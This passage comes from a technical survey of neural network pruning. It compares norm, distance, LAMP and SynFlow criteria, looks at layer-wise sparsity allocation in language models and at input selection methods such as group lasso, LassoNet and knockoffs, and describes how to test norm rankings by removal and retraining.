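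The rule can miss duplicates in a larger layer because the sum weights distant and near filters equally. Adding three more filters with a norm of 3, each using an input no other filter uses, raises D's sum to 15.99 and F's to 15.81. The rule now removes F, although D and E are still nearly identical. Checking each filter's distance to its nearest neighbour is a better way to find duplicates.

Two filters can also be duplicates even when their weights differ in scale. Filters with weights (3, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0) give the same channel after batch normalisation, but the Euclidean distance between them is 2.7. Cosine distance would match them because it compares only directions. On ResNet-110, He and colleagues got 93.56% accuracy with cosine distance and 93.73% with Euclidean distance, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

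In their experiments, the distance rule usually gave slightly higher accuracy than the norm rule. On a trained VGG network with an accuracy of 93.58%, pruning by distance reduced accuracy to 80.38% before retraining, and pruning by norm reduced it to 77.45%. Accuracy was nearly equal after 40 epochs of retraining, at 93.24% for distance and 93.22% for norm, but after 160 epochs it was 94.00% and 93.28%. He and colleagues also pruned during training, setting the selected filters to zero at the end of every epoch. With this method, accuracy under the distance rule was 0.68 percentage points higher on ResNet-18 and 0.04 points lower on ResNet-34. *Neural Network Compression Framework for fast model inference* (2020), which describes a software toolkit with both rules, also reports slightly better accuracy for the geometric median after the same retraining.

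### Why the rankings mostly agree

One would expect small gains if both rules choose nearly the same filters. In *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020) compared rankings by l1 norm, l2 norm, distance to the geometric median and sum of distances. Spearman's coefficient between the rankings was above 0.9 in most layers. The l1 norm and the sum of distances ranked the same eight filters lowest in one layer of VGG-16, and agreed on seven of the lowest eight in one layer of ResNet-18.

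Huang and colleagues explain this by the distribution of trained weights. Within a layer, the filters look roughly like independent random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with about the same variance for every weight. The geometric median of such filters is close to zero, so a filter's distance from it is almost exactly its norm. The sum of a filter's distances to the others also grows with its norm. Two unrelated filters with norms a and b are about √(a² + b²) apart, so the smallest filter is closest to all the others. For the same reason, F moved to the bottom once the layer contained enough unrelated filters.

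Most layers passed statistical tests of this description across many networks, training methods and tasks. The exceptions were mainly early layers with few filters. The second layer of a VGG-16 failed with 64 filters but passed when Huang and colleagues widened it to 256. The description holds only for well-trained networks, so it may not apply to filters pruned partway through training.

Other kinds of score give less similar rankings. Gamma and one of two gradient-based scores ranked filters much as the norm did in some layers but not in others.

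### How much the norms differ by chance

The bell-curve description also predicts how far apart the norms should be. If a filter has d independent weights with standard deviation σ, its l2 norm averages about σ√d and has a standard deviation of about σ/√2. Dividing the second by the first gives a relative spread of

1 ÷ √(2d)

A 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights if it takes in three colour channels, and 2,304 if it takes in 256 channels.

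| Weights per filter | Relative spread, l2 norm | Relative spread, l1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| 576 | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 2,304 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Among 256 filters with 2,304 weights each, the smallest norm would typically be only about 4% below the average.

Huang and colleagues conclude that this problem affects the l1 norm less. They measure spread as the variance of the norms divided by their mean. This ratio is about σ/(2√d) for the l2 norm, which shrinks as filters grow, and about 0.46σ for the l1 norm at any filter size. But the ratio depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying every weight by 10 makes the ratio ten times as large without making the filters any easier to tell apart.

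The standard deviation divided by the mean does not have this defect. For the l1 norm, the standard deviation is about 0.60σ√d and the mean is about 0.80σd, so the ratio is about 0.76/√d. This is only 7% larger than the l2 ratio of 0.71/√d and shrinks at the same rate as filter size grows, so switching to the l1 norm hardly helps.

Real norms can spread more widely than chance predicts. Filters in the last layer of ResNet-18 have 4,608 weights, so their norms should have a relative spread of 1%, and nearly all should lie within 2% or 3% of the average. He and colleagues found a much wider range, 0.8 to 1.0. Weights within the same 3 × 3 window are somewhat correlated, but this could at most triple the predicted spread. These filters differ in scale for some reason besides chance, which may or may not be importance. In any layer, if the measured relative spread is close to 1/√(2d), where d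 is the number of weights per filter, the ranking is mostly noise.

Filters with nearly equal norms may still differ in importance. Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials in which they removed a random tenth of the filters in each layer of a VGG-16 and retrained it. Accuracy ranged from 71.41% to 72.65%, although the l2 norms in most layers were too close to distinguish. They take this as a sign that norms may not represent importance. Some of the variation may come from randomness in retraining.

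### What sets the scale of a layer

A ranking across layers compares weights that started at different sizes. Kaiming initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2/d, where d is the number of weights in the filter, so larger filters start with smaller weights. This keeps signals at a similar strength from layer to layer. The table shows typical weight sizes before training.

| Weights per filter | Standard deviation of a weight | l2 norm of a filter | l1 norm of a filter |
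|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.272 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 2,304 | 0.029 | 1.4 | 54 |

A single threshold on individual weights would therefore remove mostly the weights of large filters, while a single threshold on l1 norms would remove the small filters. Huang and colleagues found the second pattern in a trained ResNet-56, where filters in the first stage had much smaller norms than those in deeper layers, so a global ranking would remove the first stage before anything else. In VGG-16, the l1 and l2 norms gave similar rankings within layers but clearly different ones across the whole network.

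Training changes these sizes without making them a measure of importance. Under plain gradient descent, the conservation law for rescaling tends to even out the total squared weight of the layers, so layers with more weights have smaller weights. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) observed this in a trained VGG-19 in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. AdamW instead tends to give individual weights about the same typical size in every normalised layer. A global threshold on individual weights is then more reasonable, but a threshold on filter norms still favours filters with more weights, and a threshold on gamma depends on each layer's arbitrary scale.

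*A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network Pruning* (2021) argues that global pruning removes roughly equal numbers of weights from every layer. The argument models small weights as being assigned to layers at random. This assumes that the layers have similar sizes and weight distributions, which is the point in dispute.

### Layer collapse

Suppose an untrained network has one layer with 27 weights per filter and another with 256 filters of 2,304 weights each. A global threshold of 0.15 removes about 42% of the weights in the first layer. In the second, 0.15 is about five standard deviations, so the threshold will probably remove all 589,824 weights.

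Tanaka and colleagues call it layer collapse when pruning empties a whole layer while removable weights remain elsewhere. In a plain chain of layers, gradients can then no longer pass through, so retraining cannot repair the network. They pruned an untrained VGG-19 with several scores to see which layers emptied first. These were the widest layers when pruning by magnitude, the smallest layer when pruning at random, and the layer with the most weights when using either of two gradient-based scores.

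### Quotas, LAMP and SynFlow

The simplest protection is a fixed quota, such as removing half of every layer. A common refinement leaves the first convolution layer whole and keeps at least 20% of the last fully connected layer. The Erdős–Rényi kernel rule sets quotas by size. It makes the share of weights kept in a layer proportional to

(inputs + outputs + window width + window height) ÷ (inputs × outputs × window width × window height)

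where inputs and outputs are numbers of channels. A 3 × 3 layer from 3 channels to 64 gets 0.042, and one from 256 to 256 gets 0.00088, so the small layer keeps a share 48 times as large.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, let the weights decide the quotas. Their score, LAMP, is

weight² ÷ (sum of squares of all weights in the layer that are at least as large)

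and they remove the lowest scores across the network. Within a layer, the order is the same as by magnitude. The largest weight in each layer always scores 1, the highest possible value, so LAMP leaves every layer at least one weight. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant leaves its scores unchanged.

The formula comes from a limit on how much pruning one layer can change the output of a ReLU network without biases. For inputs of length 1 or less, the change is at most

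(norm of the removed weights ÷ norm of the layer) × (product of the norms of all layers)

The product is the same whichever layer loses the weights, so only the fraction matters. LAMP then assumes the layer has already lost all its smaller weights.

Tanaka and colleagues' SynFlow scores each weight by its path-magnitude (the sum of the absolute products along all paths through it), apart from the treatment of biases. Without biases, the scores in every layer of a simple network add up to the same total. A layer with 100 times as many weights as another therefore has an average score 100 times lower, and pruning in one step could empty it. SynFlow instead prunes in 100 rounds and recalculates the scores each time. As a layer loses weights, its total is divided among fewer of them, so their scores rise relative to those in other layers. Tanaka and colleagues prove that this prevents pruning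 from emptying a layer if each round removes less than one layer's total score whenever possible.

A network with one positive input x and four ReLU neurons shows how the rules differ. The output is the sum of the neurons' contributions.

| Neuron | Weight in | Weight out | SynFlow score of both | LAMP score in | LAMP score out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.44 | 1 |
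| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The engineer removes four of the eight weights without retraining:

| Rule | Incoming weights kept | Outgoing weights kept | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | all | all | 0.123 |
| One magnitude threshold | all | none | 0 |
| Half of each layer | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.10, 0.04 | 0.080 |
| LAMP | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
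| SynFlow | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.10, 0.04 | 0.104 |

A single magnitude threshold across layers removes every weight in the outgoing layer. A quota and LAMP prevent this, but they keep weights that have no effect because they rank each layer without accounting for the layers next to it. LAMP, for example, keeps the incoming weight of 0.9 after deleting the only weight that uses neuron 1's output. SynFlow does best because it keeps complete paths. This example favours SynFlow, since every weight is positive and no contributions cancel.

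In larger tests, Lee and colleagues compared LAMP with a global threshold and three kinds of quota, pruning in rounds and retraining after each. LAMP did best on all the image networks they tried. An EfficientNet-B0 pruned with LAMP to 1.44% of its weights reached 88.1% accuracy on the ten-class test, compared with 77.8% for Erdős–Rényi quotas. On VGG-16 with 1.15% of the weights left, pruning in rounds rather than in a single step improved accuracy by only about 1 percentage point for LAMP, but by almost 42 for equal quotas.

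Tanaka and colleagues tested SynFlow on untrained networks, using 12 combinations of network and image dataset. It consistently beat magnitude pruning, random pruning and the two gradient scores when less than about 3% of the weights remained. When more weights remained, the gradient scores sometimes did better.

### Where a single threshold does well

Global magnitude pruning often works despite this, as it did for Gonon and colleagues on the ResNet-18 they had not rescaled. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) states that global pruning tends to beat pruning each layer separately because it can leave important layers denser, which fixed equal quotas prevent.

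Retraining between rounds of pruning also helps prevent a global threshold from removing every weight in a layer. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that gradient descent evens out the layers' sums of squared weights after each round, so the remaining weights in a heavily pruned layer grow relative to those in other layers. With too few rounds, layers still lost all their weights.

The retraining procedure can change how pruning methods rank. Lee and colleagues repeated their VGG-16 test but reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training before retraining. At low sparsity, a global threshold then beat the Erdős–Rényi quotas, which had been LAMP's strongest competitor in the main tests, but LAMP still outperformed both.

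### Sharing out sparsity in language models

Transformers contain several types of weight matrix, and the size of the weights differs between types. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gradually pruned the small language model OPT-125M while training continued, in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They compared three scores, both with the same sparsity in every layer and with a single ranking for the whole model. The table gives perplexity at 90% sparsity; before pruning, perplexity was 27.60.

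| Score | Same sparsity per layer | One global ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 47.62 | 54.79 |
| Weight × gradient | 56.32 | 54.30 |
| ½ × curvature × weight² | 44.49 | 43.84 |

Ranking across all layers at once made magnitude pruning worse but improved results for the other scores. At 70% sparsity, global magnitude pruning had already removed nearly all the weights from some of attention's value and output matrices, while leaving the query and key matrices fairly dense. The curvature score is the Optimal Brain Damage saliency, with the optimiser's running average of squared gradients in place of the curvature. It estimates a change in loss, so its values can be compared across layers, whereas magnitudes have no such common unit.

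The benefit of ranking weights globally can be small, even with a score built for global comparison. Randrianantenaina and colleagues tested their magnitude-times-gradient score with one global ranking and with equal sparsity in every matrix. Global ranking did better in all ten comparisons on one collection of text but gave mixed results on another. For LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, switching from equal sparsity to global ranking lowered perplexity from 8.30 to 8.20 on the first collection but raised it from 6.58 to 6.66 on the second.

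Several methods keep a local score such as Wanda's and choose each layer's sparsity separately. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (Jing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main approaches. OWL (2024) sets a layer's sparsity based on its share of outlier signals. ATP (2025) raises sparsity in equal steps from the first layer to the last, because an error in an early layer raises the minimum error of all later ones. Other methods search for good sparsity levels by repeated trial pruning.

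Jing and colleagues add that later layers can partly correct an error. They added random noise to the output of single layers in LLaMA-2-7B, at 1% of the output's size. Noise added in early layers usually grew as it passed through the model, while noise added in middle and late layers shrank. Noise 100 times smaller grew wherever they added it, so tests with tiny changes can wrongly predict the effect of changes as large as pruning. Shifting sparsity towards layers whose errors shrink reduced the perplexity of models pruned with OWL and a similar method by about 7% at 70% sparsity.

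*PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026) also adjusts sparsity by signal size. It compares the 99th percentile of each layer's absolute signals with the average of that value over all layers. It then moves the layer's sparsity by up to 5 percentage points from the target and prunes with a version of Wanda's score. At 50% sparsity, this lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B from 12.92 to 10.96, but made almost no difference to LLaMA-3-8B (10.48 and 10.45) and none to Mistral-7B.

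The gain on LLaMA-2-7B is measured against a weak baseline. Peiqi Yu and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.42 for ordinary Wanda on the same model at the same sparsity, far better than PALS. Jamshidi and Shvets use the mean absolute input instead of its l2 norm and compare weights across a whole layer instead of within each output, which may explain part of the gap. They write that layers with large outliers get less sparsity, but their printed formula gives those layers more, so anyone using the method would need to check the code.

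Jamshidi and Shvets's tests suggest keeping sparsity similar across layers. Perplexity rose from 12.37 when sparsity could vary by 10 percentage points either way to 31.58 at 20 points and 67.21 with no limit, though each figure comes from one run. Setting each layer's sparsity from gradients worked worse than setting it at random. These results are compatible with those of Jang and colleagues, who ranked individual weights by curvature and kept training the model, whereas Jamshidi and Shvets gave each layer one gradient total and did not retrain.

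How pruning is divided among layers matters less when few weights are removed. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compared pruning every layer equally with two other allocation methods, OWL and LayerIF (2025), on models that reason at length before answering. At 20% sparsity, Qwen3-8B scored about the same on mathematics and science questions with all three, whether pruning used magnitude or Wanda's score.

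It also matters whether each block or each weight matrix gets its own share. *GroupMask* (2026) learns a separate share for each matrix, and about half of the variation in those shares was between types of matrix, such as attention and feed-forward matrices. OWL cannot make that distinction because it assigns one share to a whole block.

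## Selecting input variables from first-layer weights

Choosing which inputs a network needs is the pruning problem closest to linear regression. An input has a natural unit, unlike a hidden neuron's output, so an analyst can standardise it before training. Each input also has its own group of first-layer weights, and an ordinary feed-forward network ignores the input if all of them are zero. Unlike in regression, further layers lie between these weights and the output.

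### Adding up products of weights

Two older scores combine an input's first-layer weights with the weights that follow. Garson's algorithm, from 1991, tallies the weights on every path from an input through the hidden layer to the output and scales the result relative to the other inputs, according to RDocumentation. It uses absolute values, so the scores lie between 0 and 1 and do not show the direction of an effect. Olden's connection-weight score keeps the signs. It multiplies each input-to-hidden weight by the matching hidden-to-output weight and sums the products over all hidden neurons, according to the documentation on CRAN, an archive of R packages.

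Suppose two hidden neurons have outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Input x₁ enters them with weights 2 and 2, and x₂ with weights 1 and −1. The absolute products add up to 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so Garson's algorithm gives x₁ two thirds of the importance. Olden's score is 2 − 2 = 0 for x₁ and 1 + 1 = 2 for x₂. If the neurons are linear, the output is (2x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, so Olden's scores equal the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ in the output.

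Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared this score with others then common in ecology. They simulated data with known numeric relationships, whereas an earlier comparison of eight methods had used a real dataset in which the variables' true importance was unknown. The average similarity between a method's ranking and the true one was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the predictors correctly. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

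The good result depends on how the inputs affect the output. If the two neurons above are ReLUs, the network outputs 2 for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, but 0 for x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. Input x₁ then determines whether x₂ has any effect, yet x₁'s Olden score is still 0. Simulated data would not reveal this weakness if each predictor only ever raised or only ever lowered the outcome.

### Zeroing all of an input's weights together

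Instead of scoring inputs after training, an analyst can train the network so that some inputs drop out. An ordinary lasso on individual weights is poorly suited to this, because an input leaves the network only when every one of its weights reaches zero. The group lasso penalises the l2 norm of each input's whole group of first-layer weights. After each gradient step, training multiplies the group by

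max(0, 1 − c ÷ norm of the group)

where c is the step size times the strength of the penalty. With c = 1, a group with weights 3 and 4 has a norm of 5 and shrinks to 2.4 and 3.2. A group with weights 0.3 and 0.4 has a norm of 0.5 and becomes exactly zero.

*Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification* (Feng and Simon, 2017) combined this penalty with a lasso on the individual first-layer weights, so that each neuron also uses few inputs. Feng and Simon designed the method for data with many more inputs than observations, such as genetic measurements.

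If only the first layer is penalised, training can lower the penalty by shrinking that layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's, without removing an input. Zou and Tian (2026), in *GRIP2*, therefore add an l2 penalty on the later layers, as do Feng and Simon. *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* (2020) instead adds a penalty whenever the weighted sum in a first-layer neuron has a variance below 1.

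The l2 penalty stops the first-layer weights from shrinking indefinitely, but their norms still depend on the penalty settings, as they do whenever every layer is penalised. For an input that passes through a single neuron, making the l2 penalty 1,000 times stronger raises the optimal first-layer norm tenfold, even if the input's effect stays the same.

For their proofs, Feng and Simon replace the penalty on the later layers' weights with a fixed upper limit on the norm of those weights and the biases. They show that the irrelevant inputs' weights shrink towards zero as the amount of data grows, and that having more inputs slows this only logarithmically. Their result assumes that training finds the global optimum, which they acknowledge their algorithm doesn't guarantee. The weights may also never reach exactly zero, so an analyst would still need a cut-off.

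### What the adaptive group lasso guarantees

Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a two-stage method zeroes the weights of the right inputs. The first stage fits the network with a group lasso on the first layer. The second stage, called the adaptive group lasso, refits the network with each input's penalty divided by a power of that input's weight norm from the first stage. With a power of 2, an input whose norm was 2 gets a penalty multiplier of 0.25, and one whose norm was 0.1 gets a multiplier of 100.

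They call an input significant if changing its value can change the output of the true function. The method is selection-consistent if, as the number of observations grows, the probability approaches 1 that every significant input has a nonzero group and every other input a group of exact zeros. The theorem assumes the following:

- The outcome equals the output of some network of the chosen architecture plus random noise, and the observations are independent.
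- The inputs have a positive, continuous density on a bounded region, which rules out an input that is an exact function of the others.
- All the network's functions are analytic, which includes tanh but excludes ReLU.
- All weights stay within fixed limits, which also blocks unlimited rescaling.
- The architecture and the number of inputs stay fixed as data accumulate.
- The penalties weaken at suitable rates, and training finds the exact minimum of both penalised losses.

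The list does not include the irrepresentable condition, which the ordinary lasso needs in linear regression. The network may also be larger than the one that generated the data. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, covered only one hidden layer with tanh neurons.

The proof shows why the result is about which inputs have zero weights, not how large the other weights are. In every setting of the weights that computes the true function, a significant input must have some nonzero weight, and because the weights are bounded, its norm cannot fall below some positive minimum. An irrelevant input's weights can be set to zero in any of these settings, and the network still computes the true function. The first fit therefore pushes irrelevant norms towards zero while the significant ones stay above the minimum. In the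 second fit, the penalty on an irrelevant input eventually exceeds any reduction in squared error its weights could provide, so they become exactly zero.

This argument does not imply that an input with a larger norm has a larger effect. If we replace a tanh neuron with four copies that each have a quarter of its outgoing weight, the network computes the same function, but the first-layer norm doubles for an input that feeds only this neuron.

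Consistency also doesn't specify how much data is enough. Dinh and Ho simulated 100 datasets of 5,000 observations with 50 inputs, of which 10 were significant, and fitted networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The adaptive group lasso selected exactly the right inputs in 63 datasets, while the plain group lasso never did. The plain version kept the significant inputs in all but one run, but it failed to drop the irrelevant ones. The adaptive version sometimes dropped significant inputs. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, attribute the extra inputs to the group lasso shrinking useful weights too much, so that unimportant inputs enter to compensate. They instead use a concave penalty, which typically shrinks already large groups less.

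### LassoNet and the direct coefficient

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, attach each input's fate to a single number. Their network adds a linear model to an ordinary neural network:

prediction = θ₁x₁ + … + θₚxₚ + network(x)

Training puts a lasso penalty on the direct coefficients θ and requires every first-layer weight of input j to satisfy

|weight| ≤ M × |θⱼ|

With the default M = 10, a direct coefficient of 0.02 allows first-layer weights of up to 0.2. If θⱼ is zero, all of the input's first-layer weights must also be zero, so the input drops out of the model. Setting M to zero gives the ordinary lasso.

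On ISOLET, a set of recordings of people saying the names of letters, Lemhadri and colleagues used LassoNet to choose 50 of the 617 inputs and then trained a fresh network on them. This network classified 88.5% of test recordings correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on all the inputs. The three other selection methods they tested reached between 79.3% and 87.7%. They also added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 predictors in a dataset of Boston house prices. The model with the lowest test error used 13 inputs, 12 of them real predictors.

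LassoNet does not penalize the later layers, so rescaling could shrink its penalty too in a ReLU network, provided each hidden layer has two spare neurons to supply the missing linear part. LassoNet's selections therefore depend on how it trains. It starts from a trained network with all the inputs, then raises the penalty in small steps that set direct coefficients to zero.

### An input that acts only through a product

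A direct coefficient could be a bad guide for an input that has no linear effect. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent inputs that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

y = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The average of x₁ × y is the average of x₁²x₂ + 0.1x₁x₃, which is zero. A linear regression therefore gives x₁ a coefficient of zero, and x₂ as well, although their product accounts for 99% of the variance of y. A small ReLU network can compute y exactly:

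y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 · ReLU(2x₃) − 1.1

| Input | Linear coefficient | Olden's score | First-layer norm | Rise in mean squared error, input removed and network refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.01 |

The coefficient, Olden's score and the norm all rank x₃ first, although removing x₁ or x₂ increases the loss a hundred times as much as removing x₃. The sums of absolute products are 2, 2 and 0.2 for x₁, x₂ and x₃, which is the correct order here.

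LassoNet can still represent this function because it fits the direct coefficients and the network together. With M = 10, direct coefficients of 0.1 for x₁ and x₂ permit the first-layer weights of 1 and −1. Changing the outgoing weights of the first two neurons from 1 and 1 to 0.9 and 1.1 cancels the linear terms these coefficients add. A direct coefficient of 0.1 for x₃ replaces the third neuron. All three direct coefficients are equal, so they don't rank the inputs either.

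Simulations in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) support both parts of this argument. LassoNet selected inputs almost perfectly with 2,000 observations when the outcome was a combination of squared weighted sums, for which every linear coefficient is zero. It did markedly worse when the outcome contained products of functions of different inputs. The simulations used LassoNet's default settings, and tuning might have improved the result.

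### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Du, Li and colleagues also prove selection consistency for a method that avoids gradient descent, so their theorem doesn't rely on training finding a minimum. It covers ReLU networks too. For standard normal inputs, the method computes a table whose entry for inputs j and k is the average of

y × (xⱼxₖ − 1 if j = k, or y × xⱼxₖ otherwise)

This entry estimates the average second derivative of the true function with respect to the two inputs. The method then takes the table's leading eigenvectors and keeps the inputs with clearly nonzero entries in them. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the example are standard normal, the entry for x₁ and x₂ is 1, so the method finds both. It misses x₃ because the second derivative of a linear effect is zero. One of the theorem's assumptions excludes such cases.

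The number of observations required grows with the square of the number of inputs. A faster version needs far fewer, but it first screens inputs by the table's diagonal, where the entries for x₁ and x₂ are zero, so it could discard both. The guarantee for this version assumes that every relevant input has curvature of its own, which the inputs to a pure product lack. Du, Li and colleagues note that the first-layer weights are not identifiable, because later layers can undo any invertible mixing of the first layer's sums. Mixing can change the size of an input's group, but not whether the group is zero.

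In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) place a square matrix in front of the network and apply a group lasso to its rows and columns. A zero column removes an input, and a zero row removes a learned combination of inputs. They prove selection consistency even if the number of inputs grows like exp(n^a), where n is the sample size and a is less than 1. The guarantee requires the smallest true nonzero norm to exceed a threshold that rises with the penalty and the number of parameters, so it doesn't cover weak inputs. *A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations* (2026) imposes a similar condition for selecting learned features. Without that condition, a smaller set of features might represent the function equally well, and no method could consistently identify the right number.

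Zou and Tian instead compare each input's norm with that of an artificial copy called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations as the real inputs but carry no additional information about the outcome. The network trains on both, and an input's score is its first-layer norm minus its knockoff's, averaged over many penalty settings. An irrelevant input is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of negative scores gives an estimate of how many positive ones are due to chance. If 40 inputs score above a cut-off and 3 score below the negative of that cut-off, the standard estimate of the share of false selections is (3 + 1) ÷ 40, or 10%.

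This method limits the expected share of false selections at any sample size, provided the knockoffs reproduce the inputs' joint distribution exactly. The guarantee holds even if norms measure importance badly, although the method then finds fewer relevant inputs. The guarantee applies to the selected set as a whole, not to the order of inputs within it.

### Shuffling an input and measuring the loss

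Permutation importance ranks inputs by how much the loss on held-out data rises when the analyst shuffles each input's values, averaged over several shuffles. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen, 2007) proposes a related method, which randomises one input at a time, for neural networks in ecology.

In the product example, shuffling x₁ or x₂ raises the mean squared error by 2, and shuffling x₃ raises it by 0.02, so the score ranks the inputs correctly. The score is the same for every set of weights that computes the same function, and changing an input's unit doesn't affect it. However, it takes more computation than a norm. Five shuffles of each of 617 inputs on 1,000 observations require about 3.1 million runs of the network, whereas a norm can be computed from the weights alone, without any data.

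When inputs interact, their individual scores do not add up to the effect of shuffling them together. Shuffling x₁ and x₂ independently at the same time also raises the error by 2, not 4, because either shuffle alone destroys the product. As in regression, two nearly duplicate inputs can both score high even though either could replace the other. Shuffling one of them creates combinations that never occur in the data. To find out whether the network can do without an input, the analyst has to remove it and retrain.

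## Testing a norm ranking by removal and retraining

Ranking parts of a network by norm implies that removing the lowest-ranked ones does less harm than removing others. Anyone with the model and some data can check this. Many published tests compare the pruned network only with the original, so they don't check it. If the two perform equally well, the network could do without some of its parts, but removing different ones might have worked just as well.

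### Three removals at the same sparsity

The basic test compares several pruned copies of one trained network. One copy loses the filters with the smallest norms, one loses those with the largest, and the others lose random sets. Every copy should lose the same share of filters from a given layer. If the engineer ranks all layers together, the smallest norms may lie mostly in one or two layers, and the damage then depends on those layers as well as on the choice of filters. To test a ranking across layers, the engineer can use it to set how many filters each layer loses, then remove the same number from each layer at random in other copies.

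The copies with randomly chosen filters removed are the most important control. If the network survives the loss of any half of its filters equally well, choosing filters by norm is no better than choosing them at random. One random copy isn't enough, because removing some random sets does less damage than removing others. If norms carried no information, removing the filters with the smallest norms would have a one in two chance of doing less damage than removing one random set, but only a one in 20 chance of doing less damage than removing each of 19 random sets.

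The engineer measures every copy before retraining to find how important the removed set is while the other weights stay fixed. If the network has batch normalisation, recomputing the stored means and variances is a repair that takes little compute, but it must be done on every copy or on none.

The engineer then retrains every copy with the same data, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. Another copy keeps the pruned shape but starts from new random weights, which shows whether the inherited weights helped. Retraining gives slightly different results each time, so the engineer repeats it with several random seeds.

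Average loss or accuracy can hide damage to a rare class or a difficult task, so the engineer also measures these separately.

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Before retraining, the smallest set does the least damage and the largest set the most | The norm predicts immediate damage at this sparsity |
| Before retraining, the smallest and random sets do equal damage | The norm is no better than chance here |
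| Before retraining, the smallest set does more damage than the random sets | The ranking is misleading |
| After retraining, the copy without the smallest filters is still ahead | The choice of filters has a lasting effect |
| After retraining, all copies are equal | The remaining weights can make up for any of these removals, so the result neither supports nor refutes the ranking |
| The copy with new random weights does as well as the retrained ones | Final accuracy depends on the network's shape, not on the weights it kept |

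A good result at 30% sparsity supports only the choice of which 30% to remove. The ranking of the other 70% could still be wrong. To test the whole ranking, the engineer can delete one tenth of the parts at a time, from smallest to largest, as Chen and colleagues did with the weights of two ResNets.

### Smallest, random and largest filters

Li and colleagues pruned VGG-16 one layer at a time on the ten-class image test, comparing the removal of filters with the smallest norms, random filters, and filters with the largest norms. Removing the smallest gave better accuracy than removing random ones in most layers, and in every layer when they removed 90% of the filters. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the largest. They don't mention retraining in this comparison, so it seems to measure the immediate damage from pruning. The norm predicted that damage fairly well on this network.

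Li and colleagues also compared the norm with five scores based on the channels' outputs for all 50,000 training images. The norm did better than four of them. The fifth, a channel's average standard deviation, matched or beat the norm up to 60% sparsity and then fell behind. But they put the output-based scores at a disadvantage by measuring the outputs before batch normalisation, when their size still depends on each filter's arbitrary scale.

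Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, moved the comparison to ImageNet. They argued that pruning by a good ranking should give high final accuracy, cause little initial damage, and let the network recover quickly and with little data. They pruned VGG-16 from the last convolution layer back to the first, retraining for one epoch after each layer. They then retrained the whole network for 12 epochs, usually on a tenth of the training images.

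The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly. Before pruning, VGG-16 scored 69% and ResNet-50 scored 74.5%.

| Network and retraining data | Filters removed per pruned layer | Smallest norms removed | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a tenth | 25% | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| VGG-16, a tenth | 50% | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| VGG-16, a tenth | 75% | 43.6 | 41.5 |
| VGG-16, all | 50% | 67.6 | 67.0 |
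| ResNet-50, a tenth | 25% | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-50, a tenth | 50% | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| ResNet-50, a tenth | 75% | 51.4 | 51.8 |

On VGG-16 retrained on a tenth of the data, removal by norm beat random removal by about two points at every sparsity level. None of the five other scores tested beat the norm by more than 0.7 points. Retraining on all the data cut the norm's lead over random removal at 50% sparsity from 2.4 points to 0.6. On ResNet-50, random removal did slightly better than removal by norm throughout.

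Mittal and colleagues conclude that pruned networks recover because they are adaptable, whichever pruning criterion is used. Their figures support this for accuracy after thorough retraining. But the figures don't show that the norm is uninformative, because pruning by norm had a lead on VGG-16 that shrank as retraining improved. The lead was larger, 72.9% to 69.2%, when they pruned 75% of the filters and retrained VGG-16 for only 52 of ImageNet's thousand classes.

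Their measurements of initial damage are harder to interpret. Random removal did no more damage than the other methods, except in the first four layers, where removing the smallest filters did less. However, before they pruned each layer, they had already pruned and retrained the layers after it. They also report only one figure for each setting, so differences of half a point may be due to chance. They did not try removing the largest filters.

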